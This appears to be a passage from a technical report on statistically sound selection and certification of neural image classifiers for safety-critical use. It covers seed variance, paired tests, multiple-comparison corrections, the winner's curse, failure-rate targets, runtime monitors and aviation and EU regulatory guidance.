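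These savings are probably larger than a race between close candidates would achieve. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) reports that 12 of the MNIST networks and 15 of the CIFAR-10 networks were not robust on any image. A race can discard such networks almost at once. Some other MNIST networks were robust on all 100 images, so they could never fall behind.

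Dropping a candidate as soon as it falls one image behind is risky. Suppose candidate A is robust on 70% of images and candidate B on 60%, independently of each other, and the images come in random order. The first image on which the two differ decides the race. A passes and B fails on 28% of images, while the reverse happens on 18%, so the worse candidate wins 39% of the time. König repeated the CIFAR-10 race in 200 random orders, and this version never chose the best network.

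Sorting the images solved that problem in König's experiments, but the sorted order is fixed, so each image collection provides only one race. The images verified first also don't represent the class. A candidate that fails on its most fragile image drops out immediately if any rival passes its own first image, even if the dropped candidate is robust on the other 99. Each step also compares the candidates on different images. In a race across all sign classes, the easy classes come last. If stop signs are easy, the race could eliminate most candidates before verifying many stop-sign images.

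Sorting by confidence finds many of the fragile images, but not all. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers on photographs of images shown on a screen or printed on paper. The fifth of images with the lowest confidence on the originals contained 58% of the failures for mildly altered screen photographs and 36% for prints. Ranking the images instead by the network's average confidence in the true label under simulated corruptions raised these figures to 67% and 45%.

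König also tried F-Race, an older and more cautious method that drops a candidate only when a statistical test shows it is significantly worse. F-Race needs more computation and requires testing all candidates on the same images. It also applies a 5% significance threshold after every image, so over 100 images the chance of wrongly dropping a good candidate can exceed 5%.

A reasonable compromise is to use a race only to eliminate clearly inferior candidates. The engineers would draw images at random within each class, give them to every candidate in the same order, and set a strict threshold for elimination. They would then verify the remaining candidates on the full test set and apply the decision rule to those results.

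### Candidates that differ only in their random seed

The random seed used in training can make more difference to robustness than the choice between published training methods. Le and Cao found that proved robustness varied widely among their ten MNIST networks. They also tested whether a seed that gave a robust network on some test images did so on others, by comparing each network's results on the first 50 test images with its results on the other 50. They did this for the MNIST networks and for ten networks trained on Mars frost images.

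| Images | Perturbation size | Mean share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 83.4% |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 41.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 31.1% |
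| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 45.5% |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 57.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 73.3% |

The networks for each task were nearly equal in accuracy partly because Le and Cao stopped training each one when it reached a set test accuracy, 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars frost. The largest gap in proved robustness between two MNIST networks was 83 points.

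Le and Cao also collected 11 papers on training methods that improve proved robustness. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2 and 10 points, and none gives a confidence interval. All these gains are smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. For most perturbation sizes, however, the Mars networks varied by only about 5 or 6 points, less than several of the published gains.

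### Whether to pick the most robust seed

An engineer with ten such networks could deploy the one with the most proofs, but Le and Cao consider this unsound because it tunes the seed after verification. They add that a gain from the seed alone gives little reason to think the network has learned the structure of its task. They also mention the obvious reply that verification concerns the specific network being deployed, not its architecture.

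The reply is correct about the proofs, because a proof that a network is robust at an image stays valid however the engineers chose that network. But the share of images proved robust is also an estimate of how the network will do on new images, and choosing the highest of ten estimates makes the winner look better than it is. The objection therefore applies to the estimate, which the engineers can correct by testing the chosen network on new images.

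The correlations show whether choosing between seeds is worthwhile. On MNIST, a network that did well on one half of the images almost always did well on the other, so choosing the best seed would bring a real improvement. The Mars correlations are lower, and Le and Cao conclude that a lucky seed may not stay better on unseen data.

The Mars data are too limited to show how much of a lucky seed's lead would last. At a proved share of 62%, a score from 50 random images has a standard error of about 6.9 points, more than the 5.9 points by which the networks varied. Real differences between networks with a standard deviation of about 4 points, combined with noise of about 6 points in each half, would produce the observed correlation of 31% between the halves. With 500 images in each half, the same differences would produce a correlation of about 82%. The observed correlation is also very imprecise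 because it comes from only ten networks, with a 95% interval from about −40% to 79%.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seed. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but Jordan estimates that their true accuracy varied by only 0.033 points. The quarter of the networks that were most accurate on one half of the test set were just 0.02 points more accurate than average on the other half, so choosing a seed for its accuracy would achieve almost nothing.

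Le and Cao doubt that this result extends to proved robustness, because the variation there is so large. If they are right, the differences between seeds are mostly real, which strengthens the case for choosing the best seed.

Their point about structure matters more when service conditions differ from the test images. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that true accuracy varied between seeds by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but by 0.257 points on sketches. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, among networks with the same ordinary accuracy, results on different stress tests are often weakly correlated. The best seed under pixel noise may therefore be mediocre in haze, so engineers should score it under every relevant condition. They also need to verify the network again after any retraining,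 because the earlier result applies only to the network that was verified.

Comparing two training methods is a different task, because a single network from each method may owe its score to its seed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the seed variance of both methods to the squared standard error:

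$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{methods}}^2=\mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}^2+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2.$$

Here $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between seeds. In the paper's simulations of medical imaging, when the seed standard deviation was one point, only differences of more than three points were convincing, and a larger test set could not remove this requirement. If each method had a seed standard deviation of 4 points, the seeds alone would contribute a standard error of 5.7 points. An engineer choosing between two finished networks can leave out $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$.

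### Comparing candidates on the same inputs

Every candidate should receive the same images and, for point scores, the same noisy copies of each image. Engineers can then subtract one candidate's score from the other's for each image and analyse the differences. If $\bar d$ is the average of $n$ differences and $s_d$ their standard deviation, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the 95% interval as

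$$\bar d\pm1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}.$$

This interval is narrower than one from separate sets of images if the candidates tend to do poorly on the same images. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that this gain requires no additional testing.

Suppose candidates A and B score 99.2% and 99.6% on 1,000 stop signs each, both with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the engineers use different signs for each candidate, the 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from −0.04 to 0.84 points, so B might not be better. If they use the same signs and the scores have a correlation of 0.4, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.74 points. That correlation is realistic, since the rank correlation between critical radii averaged 0.39 across the networks that Bosman and colleagues compared.

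Checking whether the two candidates' separate score intervals overlap is a mistake. In this example, the intervals run from 98.89% to 99.51% for A and from 99.29% to 99.91% for B, so they overlap even though the paired interval excludes zero. Drummond and Holte explain that the overlap check in effect assumes that one candidate always does worse where the other does better, which is rarely true of two networks trained for the same task.

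When each result is either "proved" or "not proved", engineers can compare two candidates with McNemar's test. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains that the test uses only the items on which the two methods disagree. Suppose a verifier proves robustness on 640 of 1,000 images for one candidate and on 600 for the other. If the candidates' results differ on 100 images, split 70 to 30, a lead this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons of equal candidates. If they differ on 400 images, split 220 to 180, it would arise about once in 20. Both splits give the same lead of four percentage points, so engineers need to keep the result for each image as well as the totals.

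### Correcting for many classes and candidates

Comparing each pair of three candidates on each of three classes takes nine comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level would be 37%. Five candidates and 40 sign classes require 400 comparisons, and about 20 would look significant by chance if there were no real differences.

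The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted chance of error by the number of comparisons. With nine comparisons, the multiplier in the interval rises from 1.96 to 2.77. The paired interval for B's lead on stop signs then runs from −0.08 to 0.88, so the lead is no longer established. About 1,450 images would be enough to establish it again if the lead and the spread stayed the same.

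The correction for multiple comparisons must cover every comparison that could have changed the decision. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which compares language models on questions about medical scanners, corrects across nine question categories within each pair of models, but not across pairs. That is adequate for a reader interested in one pair, but a team choosing the best of several candidates needs to correct across all the pairs as well.

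*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction when comparing image classifiers. This method limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. It misses fewer real differences than the Bonferroni correction, which makes it useful for exploring which classes look weak, but it allows some false findings. A claim that a candidate meets a safety requirement needs the stricter Bonferroni correction.

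Fixing the rule in advance reduces the number of comparisons. If the only requirement is the floor on stop signs, the team needs three tests, one for each candidate, and can treat results for the other classes as background information.

### A fresh test set for the winner

The winning score is biased upwards, because a candidate is more likely to win if the test images happened to suit it. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that the bias is worst when many candidates perform similarly. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds the same pattern in simulated experiments, where the bias was small when one option was clearly ahead.

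*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for the average overestimate when one evaluator scores $N$ candidates and picks the best:

$$\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\;m_N.$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the error in each score, and $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three candidates and 1.54 for ten. λ is the share of the variance between scores that comes from real differences, so it is zero if all candidates are equally good. For three equally good candidates with a standard error of 0.16 points, the winner's score is about 0.13 points too high, which is more than the gap between B's score of 99.6% and the floor of 99.5%.

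For the ten Mars networks at a perturbation size of 0.0006, the correlation between halves implies a λ of about 0.47. The best network would then score about nine points above the average, but only about four of those points would reflect greater robustness. Picking the best seed would still be worthwhile, as long as nobody reported its score as its expected robustness.

The most reliable correction is to test the selected classifier once more on images not used in training or selection, and to apply the floor only to that result. The new images should come from the same groups of operating conditions, in known proportions.

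If there are too few images for two test sets, the team can use all of them for selection and widen the winner's interval instead. Zrnic and Fithian show that an interval that covers all candidates at once remains valid for whichever one wins. With three candidates, a Bonferroni correction makes the one-sided 95% margin 29% wider, while holding back half the images makes it 41% wider. With ten candidates, the correction makes it 57% wider, so splitting the images is better. Zrnic and Fithian's own method widens the interval less when the winner is clearly ahead. None of these corrections helps if developers have already used the test images to adjust the networks, but fresh images still give a valid result.

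The team should also decide beforehand what to do if the winner fails the fresh test. Testing the runner-up on the same images gives a second chance to pass by luck. To allow for this, the team can accept a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two tests instead of 5% in one, or collect another set of images for the runner-up.

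## What a score contributes to regulatory certification

An authority deciding whether to approve an aircraft or a braking system wants to know how frequently the whole system will fail dangerously, often expressed as a rate per hour. A per-class score is a probability for one noisy image. Engineers need several other numbers to convert that score into a failure rate, and the robustness test doesn't provide any of them.

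### From a per-class score to failures per hour

Consider an invented sign reader that labels 98% of undisturbed stop-sign images correctly. This is its recall, $r$. Its per-class score for stop signs, $s$, is 99.5%, and the share of images with a disturbance of the tested kind, $d$, is 10%. If disturbances are as common on easy images as on hard ones, and noise never corrects a mistake, the share of images that the network misreads is

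$$1-r+d\,r\,(1-s)=0.02+0.00049\approx2.05\%.$$

The network would misclassify almost all of these images even without a disturbance. Raising the per-class score to 99.9% would lower the error rate only to 2.01%, while raising recall to 99% would nearly halve it.

Suppose the car passes 20 stop signs an hour, each sign stays in view for three seconds, and the camera takes ten images a second. The network then receives 600 images of stop signs an hour and misreads about 12. The number of signs the car misses depends on how the system combines the images. Suppose it misses a sign only if the network misreads at least 16 of the 30 images. If errors in different images are independent, the car misses about $2\times10^{-18}$ signs an hour. If the network always misreads either all 30 images of a sign or none, the car misses 0.41 signs an hour, or about one every two and a half hours.

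The truth lies between these extremes, and a per-class score does not show where, because RoMA draws fresh noise for every copy, whereas dirt on a lens stays in place from one image to the next. Engineers have to use recorded drives to measure this dependence between images.

The rest of the system may also catch the error. If a digital map reveals 99% of the missed signs, the worst case falls from 0.41 to 0.004 an hour. This assumes the map is equally reliable for the signs the network misreads, but a temporary sign at roadworks may both look unusual and be missing from the map. Not every missed stop sign causes a crash, so the safety analysis also has to estimate the share that do.

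### Converting an hourly target into a rate per image

A network that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour, so the strictest aviation target, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, corresponds to very different error rates per image depending on what counts as a failure.

| What causes a system failure | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|
| Any single wrong image, with independent errors | $2.8\times10^{-14}$ per image |
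| Any wrong ten-second encounter, with all its images right or wrong together | $2.8\times10^{-12}$ per encounter |
| Three wrong images in a row, with independent errors | $3.0\times10^{-5}$ per image |

The tolerable error rate in the last row looks achievable, but it depends entirely on errors being independent between images. If one error in ten persisted for three images, the tolerable rate would drop to roughly $3\times10^{-13}$ per image.

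The highest class score in the gRoMA experiment was 99.91%, a failure rate of 0.09% under noise. That rate is about 30 billion times the limit in the first row and 30 times the limit in the last. The experiment used small photographs of everyday objects, so it doesn't show what a purpose-built aviation network could achieve.

### How much testing a very small failure rate needs

Hoeffding's inequality, which gRoMA uses for its error bound, requires the following number of samples to estimate a failure rate to within $t$ at 99% confidence:

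$$n=\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2t^2}.$$

Testing until enough samples have passed without a failure takes far less work. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples all pass is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 1% when $n$ is about $4.6/p$.

| Target failure rate | Hoeffding, to within the target | Samples without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 2.6 million | 4,600 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 26 billion | 460,000 |
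| $10^{-9}$ | $2.6\times10^{18}$ | $4.6\times10^{9}$ |
| $2.8\times10^{-14}$ | $3.4\times10^{27}$ | $1.7\times10^{14}$ |

When no sample fails, the sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality gives the same sample sizes as the last column.

Even the less demanding method is impractical for the strictest target. At ten images a second, collecting $1.7\times10^{14}$ images would take 4.6 billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 1,260 years to collect them, and a single failure would raise the requirement to 6.6 billion hours.

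RoMA appears to avoid this problem by estimating tiny probabilities from a normal curve fitted to the confidence values of about 1,000 noisy copies. But even if those values are normally distributed, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the standard deviation. Suppose the failure threshold is 7.5 measured standard deviations above the mean, which gives an estimated failure rate of about $3\times10^{-14}$. A standard deviation measured on 1,000 values has a standard error of about 2.2%. If the true standard deviation is 4.4% (two standard errors) larger than the measured one, the true failure rate is about ten times higher than the estimate.

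A bigger obstacle is that each curve describes the noise around only one image. Suppose one stop-sign image in a million always fails under noise and the others never do. The true failure rate is then $10^{-6}$, a thousand times a target of $10^{-9}$, but a sample of 1,000 images would contain none of the failing images 99.9% of the time. Multi-level splitting has the same limitation. Without further assumptions, engineers need 4.6 billion independent images to show that images that fail this way make up less than a billionth of the class, however accurately they score each one.

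Redundancy can reduce the reliability that testing must demonstrate for the classifier alone. If a camera system fails at most once in 10,000 hours and an independent radar at most once in 100,000, both fail in the same hour at most about once in a billion hours. The camera system then needs only about 46,000 hours of testing without a failure. But if the radar also failed in one of every thousand hours in which the camera system failed, perhaps because of heavy snow, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times too often.

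### Levy and Perl's proposal

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage procedure that would give robustness scores a formal role in regulation. In the first stage, an authority publicly sets the acceptable failure probability and defines the perturbations the system must withstand. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which also reflects a level of risk society accepts. In the second stage, the developer runs RoMA and gRoMA on sample images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if that bound is no higher than the acceptable probability.

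The separation is valuable because a developer can't adjust the requirement after seeing the scores. The procedure also needs only the network's outputs, so an authority could repeat the test without access to a supplier's weights. Levy and Perl want a new test after every material update or change in operating conditions.

If the values fail RoMA's normality test, the developer can either narrow the set of perturbations until the values look normal and mark the rest as uncertified, or calculate the failure rate exhaustively, which is feasible only for small problems. Narrowing is risky when comparing candidates, because each candidate could end up certified for different perturbations.

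Levy and Perl use an emergency-braking example, in which a network has to recognise pedestrians, to show how a developer would organise such a test. They report no measured result, so the example does not show that any network could pass.

The example also compares quantities with different units. Levy and Perl set the limit at $10^{-9}$ per operational hour, then compare it with the probability that a perturbation causes a misclassification. At ten images a second, a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per image could mean $3.6\times10^{-5}$ failures an hour, 36,000 times the limit. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. Testing the $2.6\times10^{18}$ samples listed in the table above would take about 84,000 years at a million images a second.

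The test covers only correctly classified images, so a network that overlooked one pedestrian in a hundred in perfect conditions could pass. An authority would need a separate limit on ordinary errors or a single limit on all errors.

Levy and Perl use δ for both the acceptable failure probability and RoMA's confidence threshold, so a certificate would have to give both values.

They are open about several other weaknesses:

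- RoMA and gRoMA are research tools that industry has not adopted or tested over many years.
- The authority may choose perturbations that don't match the real hazards.
- Random sampling may miss a small but catastrophic weakness and lead to the certification of an unsafe system.
- A certificate says nothing about inputs outside the tested conditions, and it lapses if those conditions change.
- Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that a safe system may fail the test.

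Repeated testing also raises the risk that an unsafe network passes. Levy and Perl expect developers whose network fails the test to retrain it and try again. If each test has a 1% chance of passing an unsafe network, ten independent attempts have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one false pass. An authority could limit this risk by capping the number of attempts or making the test stricter each time.

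### Flagging doubtful answers in service

A system can check each answer as it arrives instead of certifying a whole network in advance. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this by adding random noise to copies of the input and counting how many receive the same label as the original. If the count exceeds a threshold, the tool accepts the answer. Otherwise, it flags the answer for a person to examine.

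Each class has its own perturbation size and threshold. Katz and colleagues chose them using correctly classified images and versions of those images that an attack program had altered by at most 0.005 per pixel. They tried every perturbation size from 0.001 to 0.15 in steps of 0.001, with 1,000 copies per image. Their scoring rule gave 70% of the weight to catching attacked images and 30% to accepting genuine ones.

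They tested the tool on two CIFAR-10 networks, a ResNet with 88.35% accuracy and a VGG16 with 83.75%. The table shows its recall on five of the ten classes, meaning the share of genuine images it accepted and the share of attacked images it flagged.

| Class | Genuine accepted, ResNet | Genuine accepted, VGG16 | Attacked flagged, ResNet | Attacked flagged, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 91% | 99% | 97% |
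| Ship | 88% | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| Airplane | 63% | 76% | 92% | 86% |
| Horse | 65% | 74% | 88% | 87% |
| Cat | 51% | 50% | 91% | 89% |

Across the ten classes, DEM detected 86% to 99% of attacked images, while LID, an established detector, detected 30% to 57%. In most classes, LID accepted more of the genuine images than DEM did.

Katz and colleagues write in their introduction that success rates in some classes are high enough for aerospace requirements, but later conclude that the recall results "as a whole, do not meet the aerospace certification standards." The second statement is much better supported. For the best class, frogs on ResNet, the tool had a recall of 99% on 452 attacked images, so it missed about five. Even if it had caught all 452, the result would show only that it misses fewer than about 1% of such images. A monitor that caught 99% of dangerous errors would reduce the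 failure rate a hundredfold, which is useful but far from enough to bring an ordinary classifier down to one failure in a billion hours.

False alarms are a practical problem. On ResNet, the tool flagged 49% of the correctly classified cats. At ten images a second, it would raise about five alarms a second whenever a cat was in view, and no human expert could review them in time to help a pilot or driver. Levy and Perl also warn that people overseeing fast automated systems tend to trust them too readily.

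A second version of DEM sorts answers into genuine, attacked and unknown, so a person only needs to examine the unknown ones. Its reported precision, the share of its verdicts that are right, assumes equal numbers of genuine and attacked images. For dogs on ResNet, precision and recall for attacked images were both 74%, which implies that the tool labeled 26% of genuine dog images as attacked. At these rates, if only one image in 1,000 were attacked, fewer than 0.3% of its "attacked" verdicts would be right.

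The experiments also excluded every image that the networks misclassified without an attack, so they don't show whether DEM catches ordinary mistakes. DEM would accept a wrong answer that stays the same under noise.

### European aviation guidance

In conventional aviation practice, engineers give software an assurance level from A to E rather than a failure rate. The level determines how rigorous development and testing must be, and level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out detailed expectations for machine learning in Issue 2 of its concept paper, published in March 2024. EASA will initially accept machine-learning components only if they contain no items at level A or B, so it does not currently contemplate a target of $10^{-9}$ for a neural network alone.

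Level C normally applies to "major" failures, for which the usual limit is about one per 100,000 flight hours. Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is below this limit takes about 460,000 hours without a failure. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example could fly those hours in 46 days, so direct evidence from operation or realistic trials becomes feasible.

When a safety assessment must be quantitative, EASA asks for performance metrics that conservatively estimate the probability of each failure mode. Its suggested procedure resembles the chain from score to failure rate described above. The applicant defines the failure modes, chooses metrics, converts them into probabilities and adds a margin for unseen data. They then work out how later processing changes those probabilities and look for operating conditions with unusually high error rates. EASA acknowledges that linking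 machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult, and warns that the estimated errors are averages.

A per-class score could contribute to this procedure, especially by helping to find conditions where the classifier is weak. But a raw average is not a conservative estimate of the failure rate. An applicant would need to submit an upper limit on that rate and count ordinary misclassifications as failures.

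EASA's terms differ from those in the robustness literature. It uses "stability" for resistance to ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, and "robustness" for performance in adverse conditions. A point score under random noise is therefore mainly evidence of stability. EASA wants the applicant to set acceptable levels for both in advance, using perturbations that represent the intended operating conditions. Stability tests must cover the full range of those conditions, including edge cases. Robustness tests should include weather such as snow and fog, inputs outside the expected range, and adversarial cases. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness, but notes that they currently seem limited to local evaluations.

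For safety-related applications, the test data must share no data points with the training or validation data. The test data should ideally come from real operation, with synthetic data added where appropriate. EASA also warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new one.

EASA notes that developers usually select the model with the lowest validation error, but may prefer a simpler one that meets the performance requirements. It also asks them to analyse instability in training, for example from random initialisation. A team could therefore use per-class robustness as one of its documented selection criteria. In its objectives, EASA neither requires a per-class score nor recognises one as sufficient evidence.

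This guidance is still developing. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice 2025-07, published in November 2025. A second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still listed Issue 3 and Notice 2025-07 as proposals. It also suggested that authorities ask applicants how they selected their data, whether the data are representative, and how they verified the model's robustness.

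EASA has also funded research into which methods could satisfy its requirements. Its announcement *Artificial Intelligence* lists three main subjects for the final report of one such project, MLEAP: representative data, performance on unseen data and robustness. This research may eventually lead to accepted methods, but its findings do not constitute regulatory approval.

### When an exhaustive check is possible

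Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, argue that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set covers every possible input. They studied simplified collision-avoidance systems for which a large table specifies the correct advice at every point on a grid. A neural network stores most of the table in compressed form. The developer compares the network with the table at every grid point and, wherever they disagree, saves the correct answer in a list of exceptions. In operation, the system checks this list before using the network's answer.

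The best designs reproduced at least 97% of the table, and the exceptions corrected the rest. For horizontal collision avoidance, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table. The guarantee holds at the grid points but doesn't automatically extend to the values between them.

With this approach, a team would choose the candidate that needs the least memory and computing time in total, because the exceptions can correct even a poor network. No such table exists for camera images, because nobody can list the correct answer for every possible view of a road or runway. For those applications, Christensen and colleagues report that other researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C, including for a network that classifies runway signs.

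### US guidance and the joint industry standard

The US regulator, the FAA, has not set a pass mark for robustness either. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires AI to be shown to be safe before use, but it sets out a plan for developing assurance methods rather than a list of accepted ones. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring such systems can't rely on traditional aviation design assurance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and continued research into areas such as real-time monitoring.

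The main industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are preparing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025 and described it as a process standard for development and certification approval. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

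Until the standard is published, an applicant can't cite it as settled support for a per-class score. Even then, regulators must decide whether to accept it as a way of meeting their rules.

### The EU AI Act and the ISO standards

Levy and Perl connect their procedure to three articles of the EU AI Act. They link the acceptable failure probability to Article 9, on risk management, and the test result to Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also cite Article 33 for the independent bodies that could repeat the test. In the adopted Act, however, Article 31 sets the requirements for those bodies, and Article 33 covers their subsidiaries and subcontractors.

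Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. A minimum per-class robustness score could be one such threshold if it suits the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't set its value or name per-class robustness as a measure. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness throughout the system's life, and Article 10 requires sufficiently representative data, but neither gives a rule for choosing between candidate networks.

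Articles 9 and 15 of the Act don't apply directly to every safety-critical classifier. For aircraft, Article 108 works through EU aviation law, and EASA's Notice 2025-07 proposes specifications based on the Act's high-risk requirements. Cars are covered in a similar way through vehicle-approval law. A robustness certificate for Levy and Perl's braking system would therefore have to satisfy the vehicle rules, not just match the wording of the two articles.

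The timetable has also been uncertain. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems would start in August 2026, and those for AI in many regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods to prove robustness properties. ISO and IEC have also been working on a part about statistical methods, where guidance on scores like gRoMA's would naturally belong. The two published parts help engineers choose and document an assessment method, but they set no minimum per-class score for accepting a network in a safety-critical role.
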